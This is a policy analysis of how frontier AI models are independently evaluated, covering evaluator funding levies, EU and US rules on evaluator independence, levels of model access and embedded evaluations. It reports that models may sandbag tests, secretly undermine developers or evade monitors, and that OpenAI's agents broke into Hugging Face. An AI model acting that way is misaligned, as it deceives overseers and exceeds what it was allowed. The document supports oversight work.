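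The federal bill also gives IVOs a strong reason to be careful. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This might make some evaluators too cautious, since an IVO protects itself by writing down every doubt. But the bill would also make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, even if they had been careless. The only exception would be for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

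California and Illinois forbid fees that depend on the result of the assessment. The federal bill applies the same rule to annual audits but does not expressly apply it to the work of IVOs. Such a ban stops a company from paying a bonus for a good report, but the company can still hire a different evaluator the next year, which is the more realistic threat.

So the objection applies more strongly to a company choosing its evaluator than to a company paying for the evaluation. Two of the precedents cited by Kalkar and colleagues support this. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a financial firm. The firm always pays, but the authority can appoint the reviewer itself. American drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their clinical trials, but they cannot take their application to a different regulator.

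### Other ways to pay

Direct fees are the simplest arrangement. The company agrees a scope and price with an evaluator, gives it access and pays for the report. The taxpayer pays nothing and the price can reflect the amount of work, but the evaluator still depends on its client for income.

With a public budget, legislators approve the money and an agency either does the assessments itself or hires others, as the AI Office did with its €9 million tender. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal for private assessors and suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading labs. I find that persuasive while the number is so small, because private assessment would require creating a licensing office and a new market for about five customers.

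A public budget may not keep up with the work. The proposal also requires a government evaluation before release, and the institute warns that developers could release a model anyway if the evaluators missed their deadline. An underfunded agency would then have very little influence.

Philanthropic grants would let evaluators offer their tests without charge and without relying on companies or governments for money. But donors have their own views about which risks matter, may own shares in AI companies and can stop giving. Evaluators also need access to models, and without a legal right to it they would still have to stay on good terms with the developers.

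An irrevocable trust can prevent a funder from taking its money back. Meta put $130 million into one for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. The trust, rather than Meta, holds the board members' contracts. However, Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta for further funding.

They prefer a compulsory levy, which would work like this:

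1. A law requires companies to pay a fee in advance, based on how much evaluation they are likely to need.
2. A fund administrator collects the fees. Neither companies nor IVOs have a role in governing it, and a public body approves its budget.
3. Licensed IVOs bid for an assessment by submitting a plan of what they would examine and how.
4. A committee rules out inadequate plans, compares the cost of the rest and assigns the work. The company can object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks the right qualifications, but cannot choose its own.
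5. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds.

Kalkar and colleagues model their fee collection partly on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. This precedent covers only half of their plan, because public companies fund the board through a compulsory fee but still hire their own auditors. Drug companies' fees also fund a government reviewer rather than a pool of private ones. The British financial reviews are the closest precedent for the other half of the plan, though they involve no common fund.

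Illinois already has a small levy that requires each large developer to pay a share of what the state spends on administering its AI law. The money goes to the state agency, not the auditors, but legislators could build on the same mechanism.

### A levy in numbers

Suppose that five very large developers each need two assessments a year, at an average cost of $3 million. The assessments would then cost $30 million. Kalkar and colleagues divide their proposed fund into five accounts, and the budget might look like this (the amounts are invented for illustration):

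| Account | What it pays for | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | The ten assessments | $30 million |
| Protected reserve | Retests, replication and work after incidents | $6 million |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, reusable methods and proficiency tests | $5 million |
| Public reporting | Summaries of findings across companies | $1 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, financial audits and appeals | $3 million |
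| **Total** | | **$45 million** |

The administrator scores the developers' expected workloads at 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, for a total of ten units at $4.5 million each. The two developers that score 3 pay $13.5 million each, the one that scores 2 pays $9 million, and the two that score 1 pay $4.5 million each.

Each of the top two developers pays $13.5 million, of which $9 million covers its own assessments and $4.5 million goes to the other accounts. The developer pays in advance, so it cannot withhold the fee if its IVO finds a serious weakness. Once the developer has fixed the weakness, the reserve pays for a retest, which neither the developer nor the original IVO can veto.

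The cost looks manageable. A developer in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, and $13.5 million is about 0.4% of that annual figure. If the fund cost ten times as much, the share would be about 4%.

A bigger problem is that the fund depends on a few payers. The two largest contributors provide 60% of its income, so a refusal by either would cut that income by 30%. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want payment in advance, legal enforcement and a reserve. A voluntary fund would give those two companies much of the influence that the levy is supposed to remove.

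An IVO would also be paid by a single administrator instead of several possible clients. If the administrator favoured evaluators with a particular view of AI risk, the others could not get this work elsewhere. Kalkar and colleagues propose published rules, rotation between qualified bidders and fixed terms for the committee, which should reduce that danger.

Bidding could also be slow in a field where, by Kalkar and colleagues' figures, leading labs release a new model about every two months. Assigning an IVO to a developer for a year at a time would probably work better than holding a new competition for each model. But many of the institutions Kalkar and colleagues envisage, including the fund administrator and the bodies that would certify individual evaluators, do not exist yet.

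### Which risks evaluators should cover

Kalkar and colleagues also think lawmakers have built the system around the wrong risks. They argue that it focuses on leading developers and possible catastrophes and neglects harms that are already common. An employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, but only the screening may need an independent evaluation. Testing the model before release would reveal little about whether that employer treats applicants fairly.

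They therefore want IVOs to examine products in use as well as models, and to limit each finding to the version, setting and users examined. If a school were considering an AI tutor, for example, an evaluator with knowledge of education would assess that product and give teachers and parents findings they could use. Lawmakers would decide which products need this assessment, using criteria such as how severe and reversible the harm could be.

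Their criticism fits the compulsory schemes better than the voluntary ones. Illinois and the federal bill confine evaluation to catastrophic risk, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the same focus in California's and New York's laws on advanced models. But SB 813 lets IVOs assess any kind of AI system, and Connecticut's pilot covers privacy harms as well as injury and property damage. Two of the four critics also organise a project that tests AI in real-world use, so they have a professional interest in broader evaluation, though their criticism may still be right.

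Supporters of the federal bill defend the narrow remit as a division of labour. According to the summary from Trahan's office, states could not add their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. Fathom praises the bill for holding companies and verifiers to one public standard. The Foundation for American Innovation likes that the Department of Commerce would set the licensing criteria and otherwise intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent.

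Some in the industry object even to this remit. They complained that the earlier federal draft had an "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The division of labour is reasonable provided that the states do their share, but they may not use their freedom to deal with problems such as unfair hiring software. The shortage of evaluators is a weaker argument for a narrow remit than it seems, because judging an AI tutor in a classroom and testing a model's knowledge of pathogens mostly require different people. A wider remit would need more money and more kinds of expertise, but it need not take many specialists away from catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues would eventually make organisations that use AI contribute to the fund too, which seems fairer than charging five developers for checks on every employer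 and school.

Under the EU AI Act, systemic risk covers more than catastrophes, but an evaluation under Article 92 examines a general-purpose model and its provider, not how a particular school or employer uses it.

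## Choosing evaluators for competence and independence

An evaluator is competent if it can design, run and interpret a test of the risk in question. It is independent if the model's provider cannot influence its conclusions. A provider's own testers may be better than anyone else at finding ways to make its model fail, but they are not independent. A virologist who has never dealt with an AI company is independent, but may not know how to keep a model from refusing many of the test questions, and those refusals would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

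A regulator can judge competence from past work or by setting the evaluator a test with known answers. Independence is harder to observe, because a lenient report can look just like an honest report on a safe model. Rules on independence therefore cover things that might make an evaluator lenient, such as shares, contracts and jobs.

European law has separate rules for external evaluators, whom a provider engages to test its model under the Code of Practice, and appointed experts, who evaluate a model for the European Commission under Article 92. An organisation could therefore be acceptable in one role but not the other. In its call for a workshop on external evaluators, the Commission said the event was not meant to cover the requirements for appointed experts or the Scientific panel.

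| | External evaluators | Appointed experts |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The provider | The Commission |
| Whose influence counts | That provider, its subsidiaries and associates | Any provider |
| How far back the rules look | No set period | At least 12 months |
| How the rules define competence | Expertise in the risk, and experience of evaluating models | Selection criteria in the Commission's call, if it uses one |
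| What a provider can do about an evaluator it dislikes | Choose another | Send the Commission its objections |

### When the Code requires an external evaluation

The Code is voluntary, but a provider that signs it commits to the safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must test it for each systemic risk and have qualified, independent external evaluators test it. There are two exceptions.

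The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider needs to know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The reference model must also have been through the Code's full risk assessment, unless it was already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025. The provider then compares the two. The new model qualifies if:

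- the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm;
- it scores no higher on simple benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk;
- the provider knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

This is sensible for a smaller or cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. But the conditions do not require outsiders to have tested the reference model. A provider could compare model B with model A, and then model C with model B, each slightly more capable than the last, and perhaps never engage an external evaluator. The Code requires a safety margin in these comparisons, and the provider has to justify them to the AI Office, but staff there would still have to notice that the comparisons form a chain.

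The first exception should rarely help a provider whose new model is clearly its most capable, so the second exception matters more in that case. It applies when a provider searches early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint anyone qualified. The provider can then go ahead without independent evaluators, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

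Because of this exception, very strict criteria could lead to fewer external evaluations. The fewer organisations qualify, the more easily a provider can say that it found none.

The supply of evaluators is already tight. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess, which makes 20 to 60 combinations of provider and risk even if each provider releases only one model. One evaluator can cover several combinations, but CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the American companies are turning to a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits.

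To be adequately qualified, an external evaluator needs expertise in the risk, technical skill and experience in evaluating models. It must also have information security measures and agree to protect any confidential commercial information it needs to see. For evaluation teams in general, the Code gives examples of suitable qualifications: a relevant PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; a published evaluation method that is widely used or has passed peer review; or three years' work in a relevant field. A virologist with a PhD could meet the first of these without ever having tested a model, so the Code calls for teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk.

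The Code defines an evaluator as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and is free from the provider's control in reaching its conclusions. Any evaluator that the provider pays would struggle to meet the first condition if it were read literally. The Code presumably does not mean that every fee is disqualifying, which leaves open how much dependence is too much.

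A signatory that uses an external evaluator must explain its choice to the AI Office "based on the qualification criteria", which cover expertise, security and confidentiality. On a literal reading, the signatory has to explain why its evaluator is competent but not why the evaluator is independent.

### The AI Office's scoring system

The AI Office wants to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, where experts from 19 of the 20 organisations it had selected took part. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, qualifications include subject expertise and the skills needed to evaluate systemic risks, while independence covers freedom from the provider's financial, managerial and operational influence.

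In ordinary terms, a provider has financial influence if the evaluator needs its money, for instance because the provider supplies most of the evaluator's income. It has managerial influence if it has a say in who runs the evaluator, and operational influence if it controls how the evaluator works, perhaps by supplying the staff or choosing the tests.

The participants generally liked the proposal but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The office replied at the workshop and in a written report published on 21 October 2026. The office says the report gives its current view, which may change as the field develops.

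Money and management understandably attracted comment. A contract can protect operational independence fairly well, for example by giving the evaluator the final say over its methods, but it can't stop the evaluator from needing the provider's next contract. The participants were not neutral either. The office had selected them for their experience of evaluating models or their work on AI governance, so it may well score some of the same organisations later. They were the right people to ask what is practical, but the office should be careful about letting them decide how much dependence is acceptable.

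A score can show the difference between an evaluator that gets 5% of its income from a provider and one that gets 60%, which a simple pass or fail cannot. But if the two marks are added together, a high mark for competence could make up for a low one for independence. Suppose the office marked each out of 10 and required a total of 12. A testing department newly spun off from a company, and still dependent on that company's fees, might get 10 for competence and 2 for independence, and pass. If the office also required at least 5 on each, the spin-off would fail, while an evaluator with 6 on each would still pass.

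The score would serve as guidance for providers, not as a licence like those in the American bills. The office assesses whether providers comply with the Act, and they can learn from its published criteria which evaluators it is likely to find credible. A provider could presumably still hire a low-scoring evaluator, but the office might give the results little weight.

### How the Commission judges an appointed expert

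Article 3 of the regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 sets the rules for appointed experts. The Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources; contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months; and earlier appointments as an evaluator on the Commission's behalf. Article 3 does not specify whether those appointments count for or against an expert.

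None of these ties automatically disqualifies an evaluator. The Commission can appoint an excellent evaluator that has a minor tie to a provider, but it has to be ready to defend that choice.

In its call for members of the Scientific panel, the European Commission (2025) banned applicants from working for a provider only from the day they applied, so a consultant whose contract with OpenAI ended the day before could apply. If the Commission later chose that person to evaluate a model, Article 3 would apply and the old contract might count against them. The Commission should therefore not treat a seat on the panel as proof of independence.

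Every appointed expert must also make a declaration of interest, on the same terms as a panel member. *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity*, as reproduced by Springlex, requires the declaration to list any interest that may compromise the expert's independence. This requirement is much broader than the factors in Article 3 and could include an old job or a shareholding. The declaration depends on the expert's honesty and on somebody at the Commission checking the answers.

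A provider can object to an expert by sending reasoned observations, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end an appointment because of these observations only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also end an appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to keep information secure.

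The high standard of proof is probably necessary, because otherwise a provider could delay an investigation by objecting to one expert after another. But Article 3 sets no deadline for objections, so a provider could wait to object until it saw how the evaluation was going. The Commission could reduce that risk by asking for objections before the work starts.

The main omission is that Article 3 does not cover the jobs experts take after their appointment, though they must remain independent during it. The same regulation is stricter with the outside lawyers and technical experts a provider hires to read the unredacted file in a case that could lead to a fine. They must promptly tell the Commission if they go to work for the provider, or for another company in its markets, during the investigation or in the three years after it. It is odd that experts who have evaluated the model for the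 Commission have no such duty.

Article 3 also has no test of competence. When the Commission issues a call for experts, it sets the selection criteria in that call, so it could use the part of the scoring system that covers qualifications if that part works well.

### Three hard cases

The Commission can still consider an appointed expert's contract that ended 13 months before the evaluation, because the 12-month look-back period is a minimum. It probably should if the contract was large or if the expert worked on an earlier version of the same model. The period is counted back from the evaluation, not from the day the Commission first vetted the expert, so a check made when an expert joined a standing list could be out of date by the time of the test.

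The Code sets no fixed period. Its test is whether the evaluator currently depends on the provider. A past fee creates little dependence, but hoping for future work can create a lot, so an evaluator that has been paid and expects no more work may be more independent than one that has never had a contract but badly wants one.

Scientific journals use a longer period: *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). But its rule concerns disclosure, which burdens a field much less than exclusion does. The Commission could ask experts to declare contracts from the past four years and normally exclude them only for the most recent ones.

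Free computing credits from a provider cannot in themselves disqualify an evaluator, because the Code expects providers to supply the computing that an external evaluation needs. It also requires them to give some external evaluators free access to models already on the market, so that problems can be found after release.

Credits from an AI provider can make an evaluator less independent, depending on what the credits are for. If the evaluator can use them only for the test, it gains nothing from them once the test is over. If it can also spend them on its own research, they are closer to a grant, and the evaluator may worry about losing them. A small non-profit with half a million dollars of such credits could depend on the provider more than a large firm with a paid contract of the same size.

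Under Article 3, research credits might count as shared resources, and their terms might count as a contract. But anyone who pays for ChatGPT also has a contract with OpenAI, and nobody would call that a conflict of interest. The Commission will have to judge such arrangements by their size and purpose. For its own evaluations, it could avoid the problem by paying for the computing.

**A team of former employees** is the hardest of the three cases, because the team's knowledge and its ties to the company both come from having worked there. Former employees know how the company builds its models and where its tests are weak, but they may also have friends there and still own shares. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that AI company staff usually cannot sell their equity for a certain period, so even those who wanted to give up their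 shares might have to wait.

On a literal reading, Article 3 treats past employment more strictly for an individual than for an organisation. If the Commission appoints one person who left a provider six months ago, that person's old employment contract is a contract between the expert and the provider. If it appoints an organisation, the organisation is the expert, and its staff's old contracts are not its own. Ten people who had just left the same provider could therefore found a non-profit that has no past contract with it. The declaration of interest should reveal these past ties, and the Commission would be wise to ask for one from each member of the team.

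The evaluators' own standard has a similar gap. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organisations. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance*. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Its checklist covers whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the provider or a direct competitor at the same time. Bak-Coleman objects that this misses people who have just left, have just finished a consultancy or are negotiating a job.

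In one recent example, a METR report evaluating OpenAI credited a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to METR, and the report's checklist did not mention the old job. In another, an evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but could still answer "no" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. These examples show that a truthfully completed checklist can omit ties that most readers would want to know about. They do not show that anybody softened a finding.

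A reasonable rule would require former employees to sell their shares where they can and to wait a year or two before evaluating their old employer. They could still evaluate other companies' models, though someone who holds shares in one AI company also has a financial interest in how its rivals do.

Evaluator organisations can also have ties to a provider's rivals. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of its assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake, if Anthropic still holds it, but does not expressly prevent a competitor from controlling an evaluator. The Code's definition also focuses on dependence on the provider that signed the Code. Article 3 is better because it covers ties to any provider.

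### Would strict rules exclude the best evaluators?

The people who know most about testing advanced models mostly learned how to do it inside AI companies or under contract to them. Kalkar and colleagues observe that external evaluations typically happen because a company has agreed to or commissioned them. An organisation that refused all such work would be very independent but have little chance to practise on unreleased models.

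Putting too much weight on independence also risks leaving out technical expertise. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, writes that European expert groups have often contained only AI generalists, many of them far from current technical work. Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, wanted the panel to include people outside the leading companies who had tested models, but these people are also the most likely to have signed contracts with providers.

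The argument from scarcity is much stronger for external evaluators than for appointed experts. Suppose that ten organisations can test a model for loss of control, and that in the past year four worked for OpenAI, four others worked only for Anthropic or Google, and two worked for no provider. If OpenAI needs an external evaluator, excluding its own recent contractors leaves six candidates, while excluding recent contractors of any provider leaves two.

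Two candidates would be far too few for all the providers that need tests before a release, but they might be enough for the Commission, which needs one good team for an occasional investigation. The Commission can therefore set stricter requirements for evaluators than the Code does. It also has more reason to, because its findings can lead to an order against a company.

Rules on contracts and shares do not cover friendships, shared funders or a common view of what is dangerous. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the forum's members belong to one ecosystem, which grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have long paid for work on existential risk from AI. Some people have held roles at several organisations. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, and Guidelight's chief executive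 advised OpenAI on policy and ethics before running the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy.

It is unclear which way these ties would bias an evaluation. An evaluator may find it hard to tell a former colleague that a model is unsafe, but one who fears that AI could kill everyone has little reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues warn of both industry capture and ideological capture, which could bias results in opposite directions. A more likely effect is that evaluators who share an outlook look for the same risks and miss the same problems. Five organisations that all worry about loss of control might agree with each other while neglecting manipulation or discrimination.

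Personal contacts also have some value, because they help evaluators find out what is happening inside a company. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. A regulator that excluded everyone with friends at an AI company would lose many of its best-informed people, and excluding people for their opinions would be improper. The regulator can do more by changing how it puts teams together.

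One remedy is rotation, which requires a provider to change evaluators after a certain number of assessments. This limits both familiarity and the income an evaluator can expect from one client. But a new team needs time to learn how a company works, and it may start on worse terms. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic said it lets evaluators it already knows decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new firms until they have a working relationship. Under those terms, frequent rotation would let Anthropic block more reports. It would help to overlap the evaluators' appointments, so that an experienced one stays on while another joins.

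AI companies' worries about trade secrets could make evaluators more dependent on them. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to arrange embedded evaluations, in which outsiders get employee-like access for an extended period. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it could leave a small evaluator with a single large client. If regulators accept such a rule, they should at least limit it to individual staff, so that the organisation can work for several companies through separate teams.

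Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest when people move between working for AI companies and evaluating them. A period before an evaluation stops recent employees from assessing their old company, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly while they wait. A period afterwards stops evaluators from going to work for a company they have just assessed, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to regulators joining the firms they once oversaw. A long ban would make recruitment harder, since AI companies are the obvious next employers for evaluators and pay much more than non-profits do. It would be less burdensome to require evaluators to report job talks as soon as they begin and leave the evaluation if the talks continue.

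Mixed teams look like the best remedy because they keep the specialists. American heart associations let members of their medical guideline panels who have a relevant tie to a company, including a competitor of the one whose product is under review, join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Bak-Coleman cites this rule in a different context, but an AI evaluation could work the same way. Former employees and recent contractors would help design the test and explain odd results, and people without such ties would decide what the results meant and sign the report.

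Different organisations can also check each other. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to embed several evaluators with differing viewpoints and to let them say publicly where they disagree. Its minimum conditions for independence are that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. These conditions are sound, but the companies still choose the evaluators, so a company could pick several that differ in expertise but are all unlikely to cause trouble.

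Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of Accenture. A large consultancy probably has a different outlook from the non-profits and does not need one client's fees to survive, but it is also more likely to have other work from that client that it would not want to lose. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen, also a large firm, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. When signs of fraud appeared, it ignored them. Replacing small evaluators with big ones would therefore replace one conflict of interest with another, and a provider that hires a consultancy as an evaluator should disclose everything else it buys from that firm.

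## Access to models, secrecy and the right to publish

What an evaluator can find out depends on how much access the provider gives it to the model and to the company itself. Some evaluators can only send the model questions, as any customer can, while a few have desks in the provider's offices and can read its internal records. There are roughly five levels of access, and each usually includes the ones before it.

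| Level | What the evaluator sees | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | The model's replies | Will the model explain how to make a toxin if an ordinary user asks? | Did the model deliberately do badly on a test? |
| Reasoning | The working that a model writes before it replies | Did the model write that it had recognised the test? | Did that written working really lead to the reply? |
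| Internal workings | The weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activity inside the model | What could the model do if a thief removed its safeguards? | Did training reward the model for cheating? |
| Training records | Earlier versions of the model, its training tasks and its rewards | Did training reward the model for cheating? | Do the company's monitors cover all its own uses of the model? |
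| Employee-like access | Internal systems, documents and staff | Do the company's monitors cover all its own uses of the model? | How will people misuse the model after its release? |

Shallow access limited METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that o3 could have done badly on purpose without METR noticing. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites this warning and concludes that METR would have needed to see the model's internal reasoning to detect sandbagging.

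Evaluators with access to a model do not always have access to the company's internal information, or vice versa. An evaluator may read a confidential risk assessment without using the model, or study the weights without learning whether anyone at the company reads the monitors' alerts.

### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 of the AI Act mentions source code and access through an application programming interface (API), the usual way for software to send queries to a model, but leaves other technical means open. Article 2 of the regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 makes this much more specific. The Commission may request:

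- the model's source code and weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using the model;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so the Commission could not justify asking for the weights if querying the model would be enough. Its decision must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed. If an evaluator needs 10,000 attempts to measure how often a model gets round a safeguard, the test takes about a week at one attempt a minute, but less than two hours at 100 a minute. The provider must also remove any technical constraint that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

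The Commission can require a provider to switch off logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as needed to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Uuk supported this power when it appeared in the March 2026 draft, because a provider that watched the tests could adapt its model to them. The private tests that the AI Office's contractors are building would lose much of their value if a provider could read the questions in its logs.

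However, switching off logs would make thefts harder to trace. If somebody copied the weights during an evaluation, the company might never find out who did it. The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping its own record of what its evaluators do. It would also need to check that the provider had switched its logging off, which would be hard without access to the hosting infrastructure.

Article 2 does not mention interviews with staff. The Commission can request information from the company under Article 91, but a written answer, probably reviewed by the company's lawyers, is a poor substitute for talking to the engineer who runs the monitors. Article 2 also sets no minimum length for an evaluation, although Uuk had asked for periods that match the complexity and risk of the model. Uuk wanted explicit access to versions of a model without safeguards, which show the most that the model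 can do. Article 2 does not name these versions, but it entitles the Commission to every element of the model that it needs, which probably includes them.

Appointed experts may therefore see more of a model than any other outsider, but they must keep business secrets confidential and observe the duty of professional secrecy in the EU treaties. The regulation's chapter on evaluations does not give them a right to publish or require the Commission to publish anything. Uuk had recommended that the Commission release a summary of each evaluation's findings with the trade secrets removed. Without such a summary, the public may learn of an evaluation only if the Commission takes action against the provider.

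### What evaluators get by agreement

An external evaluator has no such legal powers and sees only what the provider agrees to show it. Uuk cites a January 2026 study by Charnock and colleagues, which found that external evaluators can typically only query a model, not examine its weights or internal activity. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers also give evaluators extremely little time.

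The AI Evaluator Forum wrote AEF-1 to set a floor under these agreements. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise what it asks for:

- **Access:** at least open-ended queries, and ideally the model's internal workings.
- **Resources:** enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to do so thoroughly.
- **Autonomy:** control over the scope of the evaluation, its methods and the presentation of its results.
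- **Transparency:** openness about the methods.

AEF-1 sets a low minimum for access. An evaluation could meet it with queries alone, the level of access at which METR could not rule out sandbagging. The forum probably had little choice, because a higher minimum would have excluded most of the external evaluations that companies now allow. But a regulator should not treat compliance as proof that an evaluator had enough access. The autonomy requirement is stricter. An evaluator with full access would still fail it if it needed the company's permission to choose its tests or publish its results.

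AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, so the company can still refuse access for the next one. Bak-Coleman objects that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access to pressure an evaluator that hopes to be invited back. Adan and colleagues make a similar point about free computing credits, which a provider can withdraw. They argue that independence also requires being able to keep testing from one model to the next.

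### Embedded evaluation

Embedded evaluation gives outsiders access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents. The idea spread quickly after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while the company is using it internally, before release, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it had a commercial interest in the argument, but the incident supports it.

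OpenAI let three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigate the attack. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that they had two days on site at first and six in total. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. More access would not have helped them much without more time.

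On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and committed the company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access". Later that month, executives of six companies signed a weaker commitment at the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. These commitments are all voluntary, but California's governor has asked a group of experts whether the state should require companies that develop the most powerful systems to have embedded evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

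#### Competing proposals

In its open letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. Evaluators could use the same data, tools and offices, talk to staff one to one and contact the board directly. The main exception is for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. The forum also wants protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues when the findings are unflattering.

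Apollo has a narrower design. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer makes specific claims about safety, and the evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four such claims about whether a model would secretly undermine its developer:

1. Training did not reward the model for doing so.
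2. Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
3. The model never tried it while the company was using it internally.
4. Somebody would notice if the model reasoned about doing it.

To check the first claim, evaluators would examine earlier versions of the model, the training tasks and rewards, and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo Research calls this a training-run assessment. To check the third claim, they would need the records of the developer's monitors.

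An evaluation built on claims is easier to judge, because readers know what the evaluators checked and can see which claims failed. However, the evaluators might miss a problem outside the claims. The forum's approach allows a broader search but gives less guidance on when an evaluator has done enough. The AI Office cites the forum's letter as an example of embedded evaluation, along with a white paper by GovAI. GovAI is one of the subcontractors on the AI Office's CBRN tender, and its director of policy and research, Markus Anderljung, signed the letter in a personal capacity.

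#### What the companies have agreed to

Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic may redact some material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of a model's architecture. These terms are close to those in the forum's letter, but firms new to working with Anthropic have less freedom to publish.

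OpenAI announced four narrower agreements on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
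| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and approved staff | Findings, but not about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
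| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and fix faults | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will send a team of six for four months to assess the four claims it proposed in October. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and a longer one may follow in 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than the broad survey METR proposed.

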